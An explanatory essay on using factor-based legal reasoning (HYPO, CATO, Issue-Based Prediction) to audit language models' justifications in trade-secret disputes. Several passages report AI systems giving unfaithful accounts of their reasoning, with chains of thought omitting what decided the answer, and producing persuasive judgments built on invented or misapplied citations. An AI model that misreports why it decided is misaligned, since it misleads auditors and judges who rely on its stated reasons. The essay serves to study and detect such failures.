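# Factor-based legal reasoning as a template for auditable language model justifications

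## What it means to audit a model's justification

Factor-based legal reasoning is a method of analysing court cases by their factors, which are stereotypical fact patterns, such as "the plaintiff took security measures", that favour one side of a dispute. Someone who uses the method compares the factors in a new case with those in cases that courts have already decided. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law built the method into early programs such as HYPO and CATO, which argued trade secret disputes in steps that a reader could follow. Language models now write legal reasoning in ordinary prose, and nobody can follow their steps in that way. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) traces a renewed interest in factors to the need to explain machine-learning predictions of legal outcomes. If a language model gave its reasons as factors, an auditor might be able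 to test those reasons rather than merely find them persuasive.

Suppose Marlow, a paint manufacturer, sues Dent, a former contractor, for using its formula for a fast-drying paint. Dent had signed a promise not to disclose the formula. Marlow kept it in a locked cabinet and let only three employees see it, but had also shown it to two suppliers without asking them to keep it secret. A competent chemist could work out the formula from a tin of the paint. A language model receives this record and returns a verdict for Marlow, with a paragraph of reasons that reads like a judge's: Marlow guarded the formula carefully, Dent broke a written promise, and the disclosure to two suppliers was too limited to end the formula's secrecy.

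An auditor can find the promise and the cabinet in the record within minutes. It is much harder to find out whether the verdict rested on them, or whether the next manufacturer with the same facts would also win. The justification also leaves out the chemist. That point may have carried little weight in the verdict or played no part in it, and an auditor can't tell which from the text.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Human arbitrators review each draft decision, revise it if necessary and authorise it, so they face the same problem as an auditor.

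### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, each time predicting what comes next. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the network predicts badly, a training procedure adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. Developers then refine the model in a stage the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training, for instance by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, so it contains no line of code about locked cabinets. The user supplies a prompt, which in Marlow's case would hold the record, the question and perhaps a statement of the law, and the model generates a continuation.

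Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is text that serves as reasoning before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and explained line by line why this fitted, claiming that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and preferred the coffee beans. The extra text helped the reasoning model, but the other model's wrong answer came with reasons just as orderly as a right answer would have had.

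For an audit, a chain of thought is a justification like any other, meaning a set of reasons that a system gives for its decision, whatever produced the decision. The same network generates the chain and the verdict, and experiments have shown that the chain can omit what determined the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to sort 1,000 research papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimated that 21.7% of them relied on it as an account of the model's computation, either in their methods or in arguments about safety. Only 13 of the papers concerned law or finance, and 3 of those relied on it in this way, which is too few to say much about legal work.

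### The outline of trade-secret law

In a US trade-secret case, the plaintiff must have a legally protected secret, and the defendant must have wrongfully obtained, disclosed or used it. The federal statute, officially published on GovInfo, covers almost any kind of business, technical or scientific information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, lists secrecy and protective measures as separate points for the jury.

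Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through improper means such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation. It also includes using or disclosing a secret without consent when the user knew of a duty to keep it confidential. Reverse engineering (working out from a product how it was made) is lawful, and so is discovering the same information independently. The cabinet helps Marlow because it counts as a protective measure, and the promise helps because it creates a duty. The suppliers weaken the claim to secrecy. The chemist matters because a formula that anyone can readily extract from a tin may not be a trade secret, even though Dent never analysed a tin and used what he had learned under his promise.

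### Four properties that come apart

Plausibility is how convincing a justification is to people. Language models are good at writing plausible justifications, which Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute to training on a vast range of human writing and post-training on human feedback. But plausibility is weak evidence of a justification's other qualities. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had models write judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. At first, both the researchers and the exam jury thought the judgments were formally correct and well written. However, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. The errors included citing statutes that do not exist and applying real provisions to irrelevant points.

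A justification can also be implausible but pass every other check. Suppose the model had found for Marlow because Dent failed to return his visitor's badge. The record mentions the badge, deleting that sentence reverses the verdict, and the model treats every unreturned badge the same way. This reasoning is absurd as law, but an auditor should still prefer it to the polished paragraph if the badge really decided the case, because the fault is then easy to see.

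A justification is grounded if every fact or factor in it appears in the case record. Marlow's paragraph is grounded, but would not be if it added that a guard had seen Dent photographing the formula. Legal citations need a similar check against the sources. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because the sole arbitrator had used an AI tool that invented every legal citation in the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. Invented citations are easy to catch. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes a subtler defect, in which the source is real but does not support the proposition it is cited for. Facts raise the same difficulty. The cabinet is in Marlow's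 record, but whether a cabinet amounts to "guarding carefully" is a matter of judgement.

Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI if the Quebec award had contained no invented citations. Checking that a model's justification is grounded leaves a similar gap, because it does not establish faithfulness, the property that the stated reasons are those on which the decision depended. If the auditor deletes the promise and the cabinet from Marlow's record, runs the model again, and Marlow still wins on some other ground, the original paragraph was true of the case but misleading about why the model reached its verdict. The verdict might have depended on something as trivial as the order in which the prompt named the parties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP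 Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that an offender will reoffend. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge will believe it.

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into parts that translate readily into questions about Marlow:

- *Causal relevance.* Would the verdict change if the paragraph stated the opposite of one of its reasons? If Dent's promise can become "Dent promised nothing" with no effect, the promise was decoration.
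- *Causal dependence.* Did the verdict come from the reasoning at all, or did the model fit the reasoning to a verdict that something else had already settled?
- *Completeness.* Does the paragraph disclose everything that mattered critically to the outcome? If the chemist nearly tipped the case for Dent, silence about the chemist is a defect.

They add a fourth requirement, soundness, meaning that the reasoning follows proper standards of logic or law. They partly concede that this fits awkwardly with the other three, since a model that reasons badly can still describe its bad reasoning accurately. An auditor does better to assess soundness and faithfulness separately. Similarly, a justification can be faithful without being grounded. If Dent had signed nothing, but the model misread an unsigned draft as a signed promise and decided on that basis, its stated reason would get the facts of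 the case wrong but still accurately report why it decided as it did.

Faithfulness cannot be checked directly because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, nobody has the true explanation of a model's output to compare with the stated one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

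Consistency requires that a model's decisions and stated reasons not contradict one another across cases. Suppose Pell, a glue maker, sues on the same facts as Marlow, except that Pell showed its formula to no outsiders. Pell's case is stronger, but the model finds against Pell on the ground that a chemist could work out the glue. Each justification might be grounded, and each verdict might depend on the reasons given for it, but the two decisions are still inconsistent. Marlow's promise and precautions outweighed both the chemist's ability to work out the glue and the disclosure to suppliers, while Pell's identical promise and precautions did not outweigh the chemist's ability alone. A model that always found for the plaintiff would never produce this conflict between verdicts, but its stated reasons might have no effect on its verdicts.

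Consistency and faithfulness are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead, because they examine only a model's outputs, not its internal workings. The same objection applies when an auditor deletes the cabinet and checks whether the verdict changes. This test can show that the verdict depends on the cabinet, but not how the model reasoned from one to the other. For many legal purposes, establishing that dependence is more urgent than explaining it.

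### Two meanings of "faithfulness" in legal AI

Legal papers use "faithfulness" in different senses. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, had models write arguments from lists of factors. They defined faithfulness as the absence of hallucinated factors, meaning factors that the argument attributes to a case but the input does not contain. This is a test of grounding, so an argument that cites Dent's promise passes whether or not the promise affected the output. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, likewise grade an answer's faithfulness by how far the retrieved passages support it. They score legal correctness separately, because an answer can be fully supported by those passages and still get the law wrong. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), also a legal paper, uses the word to mean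 dependence, and cautions that the citations in a model's output are not enough to show faithful reasoning. A 95% score for "faithfulness" may therefore not measure whether the stated reasons affected the output.

### What free text lacks and a factor list supplies

All these checks are hard to run on prose. An auditor cannot tell whether "guarded carefully", "took sensible precautions" and "kept under lock and key" are one reason or three. The word "therefore" links the reasons to the verdict without specifying which of them were sufficient, so an auditor who removes one cannot tell what verdict should follow. Paragraphs about two different disputes also lack common units for comparison.

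CATO's scheme has 26 factors, thirteen for each side, and arranges them under issues, the legal questions that a court must settle on the way to a verdict. With the factor numbers and issues that Bench-Capon sets out, Marlow's case looks like this:

| Fact in the record | Factor | Favours | Issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dent's signed promise | F4 Agreed-Not-To-Disclose | Plaintiff | Confidential relationship |
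| Locked cabinet, three employees | F6 Security-Measures | Plaintiff | Secrecy; also value |
| Formula shown to two suppliers | F10 Secrets-Disclosed-Outsiders | Defendant | Secrecy |
| Chemist could derive the formula | F16 Info-Reverse-Engineerable | Defendant | Value |

With a fixed vocabulary, the missing chemist is easy to spot, because a justification that lists only F4, F6 and F10 omits F16. The issues link the factors to the verdict. For the plaintiff to win, the information must be valuable and its secrecy adequately maintained, and the defendant must have used it in breach of confidence or obtained it by improper means. Without F4, nothing in the table shows a confidential relationship, so the verdict for Marlow should be in doubt. A reader can compare cases by matching their lists. Pell has F4, F6 and F16, which is Marlow's list minus one factor for the defendant, and this makes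 the contradiction between the two verdicts obvious.

Somebody still has to judge whether a cabinet is enough for F6 to apply, but any disagreement can now at least be traced to that decision. CATO also has a factor for the defendant, F19 (No-Security-Measures), and Bench-Capon observes that neither factor may apply when the plaintiff's precautions were real but too slight to count in its favour.

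The form does not make a justification faithful either. Bench-Capon describes one proposal in which a separate case-based program runs alongside a machine-learning system and produces its explanations. Such an explanation could be well grounded, consistent and convincing to a lawyer even if the system reached its verdict in a different way. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about systems in which an added component, trained on human explanations, writes the reasons afterwards. The same problem arises when a language model fills in a factor table to suit a verdict it has already generated. But according to the table, removing the promise from Marlow's record should change the verdict, and an auditor can test whether it does.

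## Comparing cases by their factors: HYPO and CATO

Marlow's factor table lists two factors for each side but does not show which pair should prevail. A lawyer would look for a decided case with a similar combination of factors. HYPO and CATO did the same, using rules exact enough for a reader to repeat the comparison by hand.

### Dimensions in HYPO

Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley presented HYPO in 1987. The program held 33 cases, the oldest from 1845, and had to find those that resembled a new dispute. Everyday resemblance is a poor guide to legal similarity. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* (2017) mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to an automobile because all were dangerous but not visibly so.

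HYPO compared cases on thirteen dimensions. A dimension is a scale along which a case grows stronger for one side and weaker for the other. The program used the facts of a case to determine whether a dimension applied and where the case fell on it. One dimension was the number of people to whom the plaintiff had voluntarily disclosed the secret. Another graded the plaintiff's security measures in eight steps. *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?* (Bench-Capon, 2023) lists these from weakest to strongest: minimal measures, controlled access to the premises, limits on entry by visitors, limits on entry by employees, marking the product confidential, a trade-secrets programme for employees, restrictions on releasing hard copies, and nondisclosure agreements with employees.

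Ten of the thirteen dimensions were cruder than this and recorded only a yes-or-no fact. Some could help only one side. For example, a bribe to one of the plaintiff's employees strongly favored the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe did not help the defendant.

Bench-Capon gives two reasons why HYPO was not suited to a statistical method that uses cases' positions on their dimensions to draw a boundary between the plaintiffs' wins and the defendants' wins. Lawyers do not reason that way, and the project aimed to model how they do. There were also far too few cases, since a typical case used no more than four or five of the dimensions and a reliable boundary would have needed hundreds or thousands of examples.

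### Citing, answering and rebutting

HYPO looked for the precedents that were most "on point", meaning those that had the most in common with the new dispute. One precedent was more on point than another only if it shared with the dispute every dimension that the other shared and at least one more. In *USM v. Marson*, a dispute over the manufacture of blind rivets, the precedent *Space Aero* shared three dimensions with the new case and *Automated Systems* shared two. Despite the different counts, neither ranked above the other, because the two dimensions were not a subset of the three.

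HYPO then built an argument in three steps, here with the plaintiff opening:

1. *Citation.* The plaintiff cites the most on-point precedent that a plaintiff won, and argues that the court should decide the new case the same way.
2. *Response.* The defendant distinguishes the precedent by pointing to differences that make it a weaker guide to the new case. The defendant also cites counterexamples, which are precedents that a defendant won and that are at least as on point.
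3. *Rebuttal.* The plaintiff distinguishes the counterexamples, emphasises the strengths of the new case, and tries to show that its weaknesses are not fatal by finding a plaintiff who won despite being as weak or weaker on the same dimension.

A defendant could distinguish a precedent by pointing to a dimension that applied to only one of the two cases, or to a difference of degree on a dimension they shared. For example, the plaintiff in *USM* had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, while the plaintiff in the earlier case, *Space Aero*, had not. If the information had also given the defendant in *Space Aero* a larger competitive advantage than it gave the defendant in *USM*, the *USM* defendant could argue that the *Space Aero* plaintiff had the stronger claim.

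### The running cases

Ashley moved to Pittsburgh in 1989 and developed CATO there with Vincent Aleven. CATO kept the three-step argument but replaced the dimensions with factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. HYPO worked from the facts of a case, whereas CATO started from a list of factors. A human analyst made the list by reading the case and deciding which factors it contained, a judgement called factor ascription.

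The examples from here on use four invented cases described by CATO's factors. Besides the four factors in Marlow's table, the cases use F21 (Knew-Info-Confidential), which applies when the defendant knew that the information was confidential.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner | Court's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent A | F4 nondisclosure agreement, F6 security measures | F16 reverse-engineerable | Plaintiff | F4 |
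| Precedent B | F6 security measures | F10 disclosed to outsiders, F16 reverse-engineerable | Defendant | F10 |
| Case X | F4, F6, F21 knew information was confidential | F16 | Undecided | |
| Case Y | F4, F6 | F10, F16 | Undecided | |

Case Y is Marlow's dispute with Dent, reduced to its factors. HYPO and CATO do not use the stated reasons when they compare cases, but those reasons matter for the later question of when a precedent binds a court.

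In Case Y, Marlow's lawyer opens by citing Precedent A, which shares F4, F6 and F16 with the new case. F16 favours defendants, but it helps Marlow because the court in Precedent A found for the plaintiff despite it.

Dent's lawyer answers that the plaintiff in Precedent A had not disclosed anything to outsiders, but Marlow had. This disclosure, factor F10, is the only distinction available, because Marlow has every strength that the earlier plaintiff had. The lawyer then offers Precedent B, which shares F6, F10 and F16 with Case Y, as a counterexample. Neither precedent's set of factors shared with Case Y contains the other's, so Precedent B is as on point as Precedent A.

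In rebuttal, Marlow's lawyer distinguishes Precedent B because the defendant there had made no promise, whereas Dent had signed one. This answers the counterexample, but F10, the disclosure, still favors Dent. The lawyer could argue that the locked cabinet makes up for the disclosure, but the plaintiff in Precedent B also had security measures and still lost.

The same two precedents support a respectable argument for each side, and Dent's lawyer could just as well have opened. Dent would then cite Precedent B, the other side would use F4 to distinguish it and cite Precedent A as a counterexample, and Dent would use F10 to distinguish Precedent A in the rebuttal.

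Case X is much more one-sided. It shares F4, F6 and F16 with Precedent A, but only F6 and F16 with Precedent B, so Precedent A is more on point. The defendant also cannot distinguish Precedent A, because its only difference from Case X is F21, which strengthens the new plaintiff's position. If a language model found for the defendant in Case X and cited Precedent B, a reader could show from the factor lists alone that it had relied on the less similar case.

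Real disputes have longer lists of factors, and a counterexample can share more of them with the dispute than the precedent it answers. *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) works through a dispute called *Motorola*. The plaintiff can cite *Aries*, which shares F4 and F6 with *Motorola*. The defendant can reply with *Eaton*, which shares those two factors and three more: an agreement that did not specify what was secret, information that competitors already knew, and independent development by the defendant.

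### When a difference matters

It is easier to point out a difference between two cases than to show that it should affect the result. Ashley (1987), in *Distinguishing*, used the term "wedge" for a reply that gives reasons why two cases differ and why the differences matter. CATO's main addition to HYPO was a way to work out why a difference matters.

CATO arranged factors in a hierarchy, with intermediate concerns such as "efforts to maintain secrecy from outsiders" between the factors and the issues above them. A link from a factor to a concern means the factor is a reason for or against that concern, depending on which side the factor favours. For example, a waiver of confidentiality is a reason to conclude that no express confidentiality agreement existed, even if the defendant had signed one.

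An arguer who wants to downplay a distinction looks for another factor that bears on the same concern. If the new case lacks one of the precedent's strengths, a different strength may replace it. For example, if the precedent involved deception and the new case doesn't, the plaintiff can point to a bribe, since both are improper means of getting the information. If the new case has an extra weakness, a strength may cancel it. In either case the two factors must have a common ancestor in the hierarchy, and Bench-Capon notes that a closer ancestor makes the reply more persuasive. An arguer who wants to emphasise a distinction shows that nothing else in the case compensates for it.

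Suppose Marlow had made both suppliers sign confidentiality undertakings before showing them the formula. Case Y would then also contain F12 (Outsider-Disclosures-Restricted). F10 would still apply, because Marlow did disclose the formula. But both factors bear on whether the plaintiff kept the information secret from outsiders, so Marlow's lawyer can now downplay F10 by arguing that the disclosure was not a lapse in secrecy, because the suppliers had to keep the formula to themselves. This is a much better answer than the cabinet, which concerns secrecy more generally. F12 also gives Marlow a second way to distinguish Precedent B, where the outsiders were under no such restriction.

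### The definitions made exact

In CATO these moves were parts of a teaching program. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, restated them as formal definitions, so that a conventional program could compute the right answer for any pair of cases and they could mark a language model against it. The language models they tested were far better at listing distinctions than at judging which ones were significant. The definitions are as follows:

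- *Case.* A case is a pair (F, o), where F is the set of factors present and o is the winner, either the plaintiff or the defendant. In the current case o is unknown.
- *Distinction.* A factor is a distinction if it favours the precedent's winner and is present in the precedent but absent from the current case. It is also a distinction if it favours the precedent's loser and is present in the current case but absent from the precedent.
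- *Strong and weak support.* Every link in the hierarchy is either strong or weak. A path from a factor up to a concern is strong only if all its links are strong, so one weak link makes the whole path weak.
- *Blocking.* A factor's support for a concern is blocked if its path to the concern is weak and the same case contains an opposing factor with a strong path to it. Support that is strong, or weak but not blocked, is effective.
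- *Emphasising.* An arguer can emphasise a distinction if it effectively supports some concern or issue for which the other case has no effective support on the same side.
- *Downplaying.* An arguer can downplay a distinction if it effectively supports some concern or issue for which the other case has alternative effective support on the same side.
- *Significant distinction.* A distinction is significant if an arguer can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it.

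"Support" here includes a defendant's factor that counts against a concern favouring the plaintiff. The paper's formal definitions of emphasising and downplaying cover only a plaintiff's factor that the precedent has and the current case lacks. The wording above follows the more general instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave the language models.

CATO used an earlier form of blocking. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) describes algorithms that block an interpretation of a case when other factors strongly contradict it.

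To apply the definitions to F10 in Case Y, we assume that F10 has a weak link to secrecy from outsiders and that F12 has a strong one. We also assume that F6 has a strong link to the broader concern above it, efforts to maintain secrecy, but no link to secrecy from outsiders, and that all the links higher up are strong.

Without F12, F6 blocks F10 at the broader concern and the issue above it. On the concern of secrecy from outsiders, however, Marlow has no factor that could block F10, so F10's support there is effective. Precedent A contains no defendant's factor on that concern. F10 is therefore a significant distinction, which Dent's lawyer can emphasise and Marlow's lawyer cannot downplay.

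Adding F12 blocks F10 at secrecy from outsiders as well. F10 then has no effective support anywhere, so Dent's lawyer cannot emphasise it and it is no longer significant. CATO gives the same result, but there Marlow's lawyer downplays F10 by cancelling it. Under the formal definitions, downplaying depends on what Precedent A contains, and F12 works only by blocking F10.

The difference would show if F10's link were strong, because F12 could not then block it. Adding F12 would leave F10's significance unchanged, although Marlow's lawyer could still sensibly cite F12 in reply. The result therefore depends on someone's earlier decision about how strongly a disclosure to outsiders counts against secrecy. Anyone who uses these rules to audit a justification has to fix such decisions before seeing the verdict, because otherwise the decisions become a way to excuse it.

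The rule for significance can also give odd results. F4, the nondisclosure agreement, distinguishes Marlow's case from Precedent B. Marlow's lawyer can emphasise it because it supports the existence of a confidential relationship, and nothing in Precedent B does. But a nondisclosure agreement is also a precaution, and Bench-Capon lists F4 under secrecy as well. The plaintiff in Precedent B had also taken precautions (F6), so Dent's lawyer can downplay F4 as far as secrecy is concerned. Under the definition, one successful downplay at any level of the hierarchy makes F4 insignificant. A lawyer would object that precautions, however many, do not create a duty of confidence.

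One test problem in Zhang and colleagues has the same pattern. The current plaintiff could show that the defendant's product was identical, which supported both improper means and use of the information. The precedent had nothing to show use, but it had invasive techniques, which also support improper means. Under the definitions, the correct answer was that the identical product was not a significant distinction. An exact rule makes it possible to check an answer, but the rule may still be a poor account of what a lawyer would consider important.

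### What factors leave out

Suppose the plaintiff in Precedent B had disclosed its secret to forty outsiders, while Marlow disclosed its own to two. The number of disclosures was one of HYPO's dimensions, so Marlow's lawyer could have distinguished Precedent B as a much worse lapse. In CATO, both cases contain F10, so the disclosures count as a similarity. CATO has a separate factor, F27, for disclosure in a public forum, but no factor that distinguishes disclosure to two suppliers from disclosure to forty.

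F16 has caused more trouble because a factor that is either present or absent cannot show how difficult a product is to reverse-engineer. A competitor might need only a glance at one product but years of expert work on another, and Bench-Capon observes that almost anything is reverse-engineerable with enough effort. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law on which CATO drew, treats the "ease or difficulty" of properly acquiring the information as relevant.

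Only three of HYPO's dimensions had more than two positions in practice, but two of them were disclosures and security measures, and much of Marlow's dispute depends on those. In HYPO, the parties could argue about where on a dimension a case stopped favouring the plaintiff, whereas in CATO the analyst decides this beforehand and the argument doesn't show the decision. Bench-Capon blames the change from dimensions to factors for the disappearance of hypothetical cases, which had given HYPO its name. Lawyers mostly use hypotheticals to test whether certain facts are enough for a factor to apply, and this is already decided when a program starts from a list of factors.

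This simplification was sensible for teaching distinctions, but later researchers wanted to recover what it had removed. One group placed CATO's factors on seven scales from 0, the best position for the defendant, to 10, the best for the plaintiff. On the disclosure scale, F12 is at 8, F10 at 1 and F27 at 0. According to Bench-Capon, their program decided 31 of 32 cases correctly, compared with 29 for an earlier version with all-or-nothing factors, and seemed to gain most from better handling of F16. The result is weak evidence for the scales themselves, because the difference is two cases and the researchers had also corrected the factors in two cases that the program had initially decided wrongly.

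Others brought dimensions into formal models of precedent. Adam Rigoni gave each dimension a switching point, where it changes from favouring one side to favouring the other. Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, objects that such points are often hard to find. In his example, a taxpayer spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there, and a court found that their fiscal domicile had changed. It is hard to say whether 60% counted for or against that finding, but a higher percentage would clearly have supported it more. Prakken's own model requires only the direction in which a dimension increasingly favours a side. It therefore cannot mark a particular value as a reason against a decision, so it cannot make some distinctions that Rigoni's can.

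Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2023), in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, consider all this an unnecessary complication. In their account, precedents constrain later decisions through factors alone, and dimensions are used earlier, to decide which factors a case contains. Precedents can guide that decision too. Suppose one court had held that controlling access to the premises was not enough for F6 to apply, and another that marking a product confidential was enough. Marlow, who let only three employees see the formula, falls between them on HYPO's scale. Marlow's lawyer could argue that the case is close enough to the second precedent for F6 to apply, and Dent's lawyer could test that claim with a hypothetical, asking whether it would be enough to keep out visitors but let in every employee.

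This division of labour suits an audit better than the graded models do, because the factor lists stay simple enough to compare mechanically. It also makes the result depend more on how factors are ascribed. If an analyst decides that two suppliers are enough for F10, the forty outsiders in Precedent B make no further difference. A justification that cites F10 should therefore record the facts behind it, so that a reader can dispute whether disclosure to two suppliers counts as "disclosed to outsiders".

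### Arguments for both sides

HYPO and CATO generated the kind of debate that good lawyers might have, but they did not compute a winner. Prakken therefore describes them as "primarily rhetorical". In Case Y, they would output the exchange between the two lawyers without indicating whether Marlow's promise outweighs the disclosure to the suppliers.

Aleven and Ashley built CATO to teach law students how to argue with cases. They tested an early version, with 45 cases, on 17 first-semester law students. Seven used CATO with Ashley as their tutor, and ten learned the same material in a classroom without it. Aleven and Ashley found that teaching with CATO worked as well as classroom teaching but no better. CATO's own answers to the argument-making questions earned 68% of the available marks on the test before the course and 78% on the test after it, while neither group of students averaged above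 56% on either test.

Those marks are evidence that comparing factors can produce arguments that a law teacher finds good. They do not measure faithfulness, because CATO reached no verdict that its reasons could reflect or misrepresent. Aleven and Ashley also acknowledged that the program left much to its users, since lawyers do not describe cases in a fixed vocabulary and CATO had no information about what its factors meant or why they mattered beyond what users supplied. They warned that students might apply the model too mechanically.

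A language model that returns a verdict for Marlow has to choose between two arguments that are both sound by CATO's rules. Neither HYPO nor CATO attempted this. Ashley and another of his students, Stefanie Brüninghaus, later added a procedure for making that choice in a program called Issue-Based Prediction.

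## From factors to a verdict through issues: Issue-Based Prediction

In *Predicting Outcomes of Case-Based Legal Arguments*, Brüninghaus and Ashley (2003) introduced Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program that predicts which side will win a case. IBP uses CATO's factors but compares cases on one legal issue at a time. It works out which side the precedents favour on each issue, then combines the results using logic. Each prediction comes with an explanation, which the statistical methods of the time did not provide. In *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) write that programs which classify legal outcomes directly from text still often fail to give usable justifications tied to legal concepts.

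### The tree of issues

CATO had a separate factor hierarchy for each issue but did not connect them. Brüninghaus and Ashley joined them in a tree based on the *Restatement of Torts*. The plaintiff must win both of the tree's main branches. The first is the existence of a trade secret, which requires both value and secrecy. The second is misappropriation, which requires either improper means or both use of the information and a confidential relationship.

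The tree ends in five issues, and factors attach to these directly, without CATO's intermediate concerns. Some factors bear on two issues, and IBP ignores one (F3, that the defendant was the sole developer). Bench-Capon sets out the assignments, of which these are the main ones:

| Issue | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Information valuable | F8 competitive advantage, F15 unique product | F16 reverse-engineerable, F20 known to competitors, F24 obtainable elsewhere, F27 disclosed in a public forum |
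| Secrecy maintained | F4 nondisclosure agreement, F6 security measures, F12 outsider disclosures restricted | F10 disclosed to outsiders, F19 no security measures |
| Confidential relationship | F4, F13 noncompetition agreement, F21 knew information was confidential | F1 disclosed in negotiations, F23 waiver of confidentiality |
| Information used | F7 brought tools, F8, F14 restricted materials used, F18 identical products | F17 independently generated, F25 reverse-engineered |
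| Improper means | F2 bribed employee, F7, F14, F22 invasive techniques, F26 deception | F17, F25 |

Marlow's factor table also listed F6 under value. That was Bench-Capon's later proposal, and IBP counts F6 only towards secrecy.

IBP gives special treatment to very strong factors, called knock-out factors, and to very weak ones. A knock-out factor raises its side's chance of winning by at least 80% over the baseline and describes conduct that trade-secret law plainly forbids or encourages. A weak factor raises the chance by less than 20%. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009) lists F8, F17, F19, F20, F26 and F27 among the knock-out factors, and F1 and F16 among the weak ones.

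### The algorithm

1. *Find the issues.* IBP treats an issue as raised if the new case contains a factor that bears on it, unless all such factors are weak.
2. *Settle the easy ones.* If all the factors on an issue favour one side, that side wins the issue.
3. *Retrieve precedents.* If the factors conflict, IBP looks for precedents that contain all of the new case's factors on that issue. If the same side won all of them, it wins the issue.
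4. *Form a hypothesis.* If the results are mixed, IBP hypothesises that the side with more wins should win the issue. Precedents that went the other way are exceptions.
5. *Explain away the exceptions.* IBP can set an exception aside if a knock-out factor that the new case lacks could account for its result. The hypothesis survives if IBP can set aside every exception. Otherwise, the program abstains on the issue.
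6. *Broaden the query.* If step 3 finds no precedents, IBP leaves out one of a side's factors and searches again. A plaintiff who would win without one of its strengths should also win with it. If the broader searches do not support such an argument, IBP abstains.
7. *Combine the answers.* The tree turns the results on the issues into a prediction for the whole case.

Ashley and Matthias Grabmair later re-implemented IBP as open-source software. According to *Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to that version, the program finds for the defendant if it cannot explain away a past case that the defendant won. It also awards most unraised issues to the plaintiff by default, but not the issue of improper means.

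IBP has to explain exceptions away because it records only the factors in a precedent and the overall winner. A plaintiff must establish both value and secrecy, so a win implies success on both. A defendant's win is harder to interpret because the plaintiff may have failed only on an issue other than the one IBP is testing. A knock-out factor in the precedent offers a plausible reason for the plaintiff's loss.

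### Running Case Y

If Precedents A and B are the only decided cases, IBP abstains on Case Y. The only factor on value is F16, the chemist's ability to work out the formula, which is too weak to raise the issue. F4, Dent's promise, settles the issue of a confidential relationship in Marlow's favour. That leaves secrecy, where F4 and F6 favour Marlow and F10 favours Dent. Neither precedent contains all three factors. If IBP leaves out F6, it still finds no match. If it leaves out F4, it finds Precedent B, which the defendant won, but this does not show that Dent should win, because the plaintiff in Precedent B had no promise to rely on.

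CATO's lawyers reached the same deadlock, but IBP traces it to the issue of secrecy. A past decision in a case with factors F4, F6 and F10 could resolve it.

Three real cases contain that combination in Bench-Capon's analyses. The plaintiffs won *Boeing*, about drawings of cockpit windows, and *Trandes*, about software. The defendant won *MBL*, where competitors already knew the information (F20). With these cases added, an explanation in IBP's style would read roughly as follows:

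In Case Y, factors F4 and F6 favour the plaintiff, and F10 and F16 favour the defendant. The issue of whether the information was valuable is not raised, because the only relevant factor, F16, is weak. F4, F6 and F10 all bear on whether secrecy was maintained. Of the precedents with all three factors, the plaintiff won *Boeing* and *Trandes*, and the defendant won *MBL*. The hypothesis is that the plaintiff should win, and *MBL* can be explained away by the knock-out factor F20, which is absent from Case Y. The plaintiff therefore wins this issue. The plaintiff also wins on confidential relationship, where F4 is the only relevant factor. The issues of whether the information was used and whether improper means were involved are not raised. The prediction is that the plaintiff wins the case.

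The language model's paragraph about Marlow left out the chemist, and nobody could tell why. IBP also gives the chemist no weight, but its explanation states this and gives the reason.

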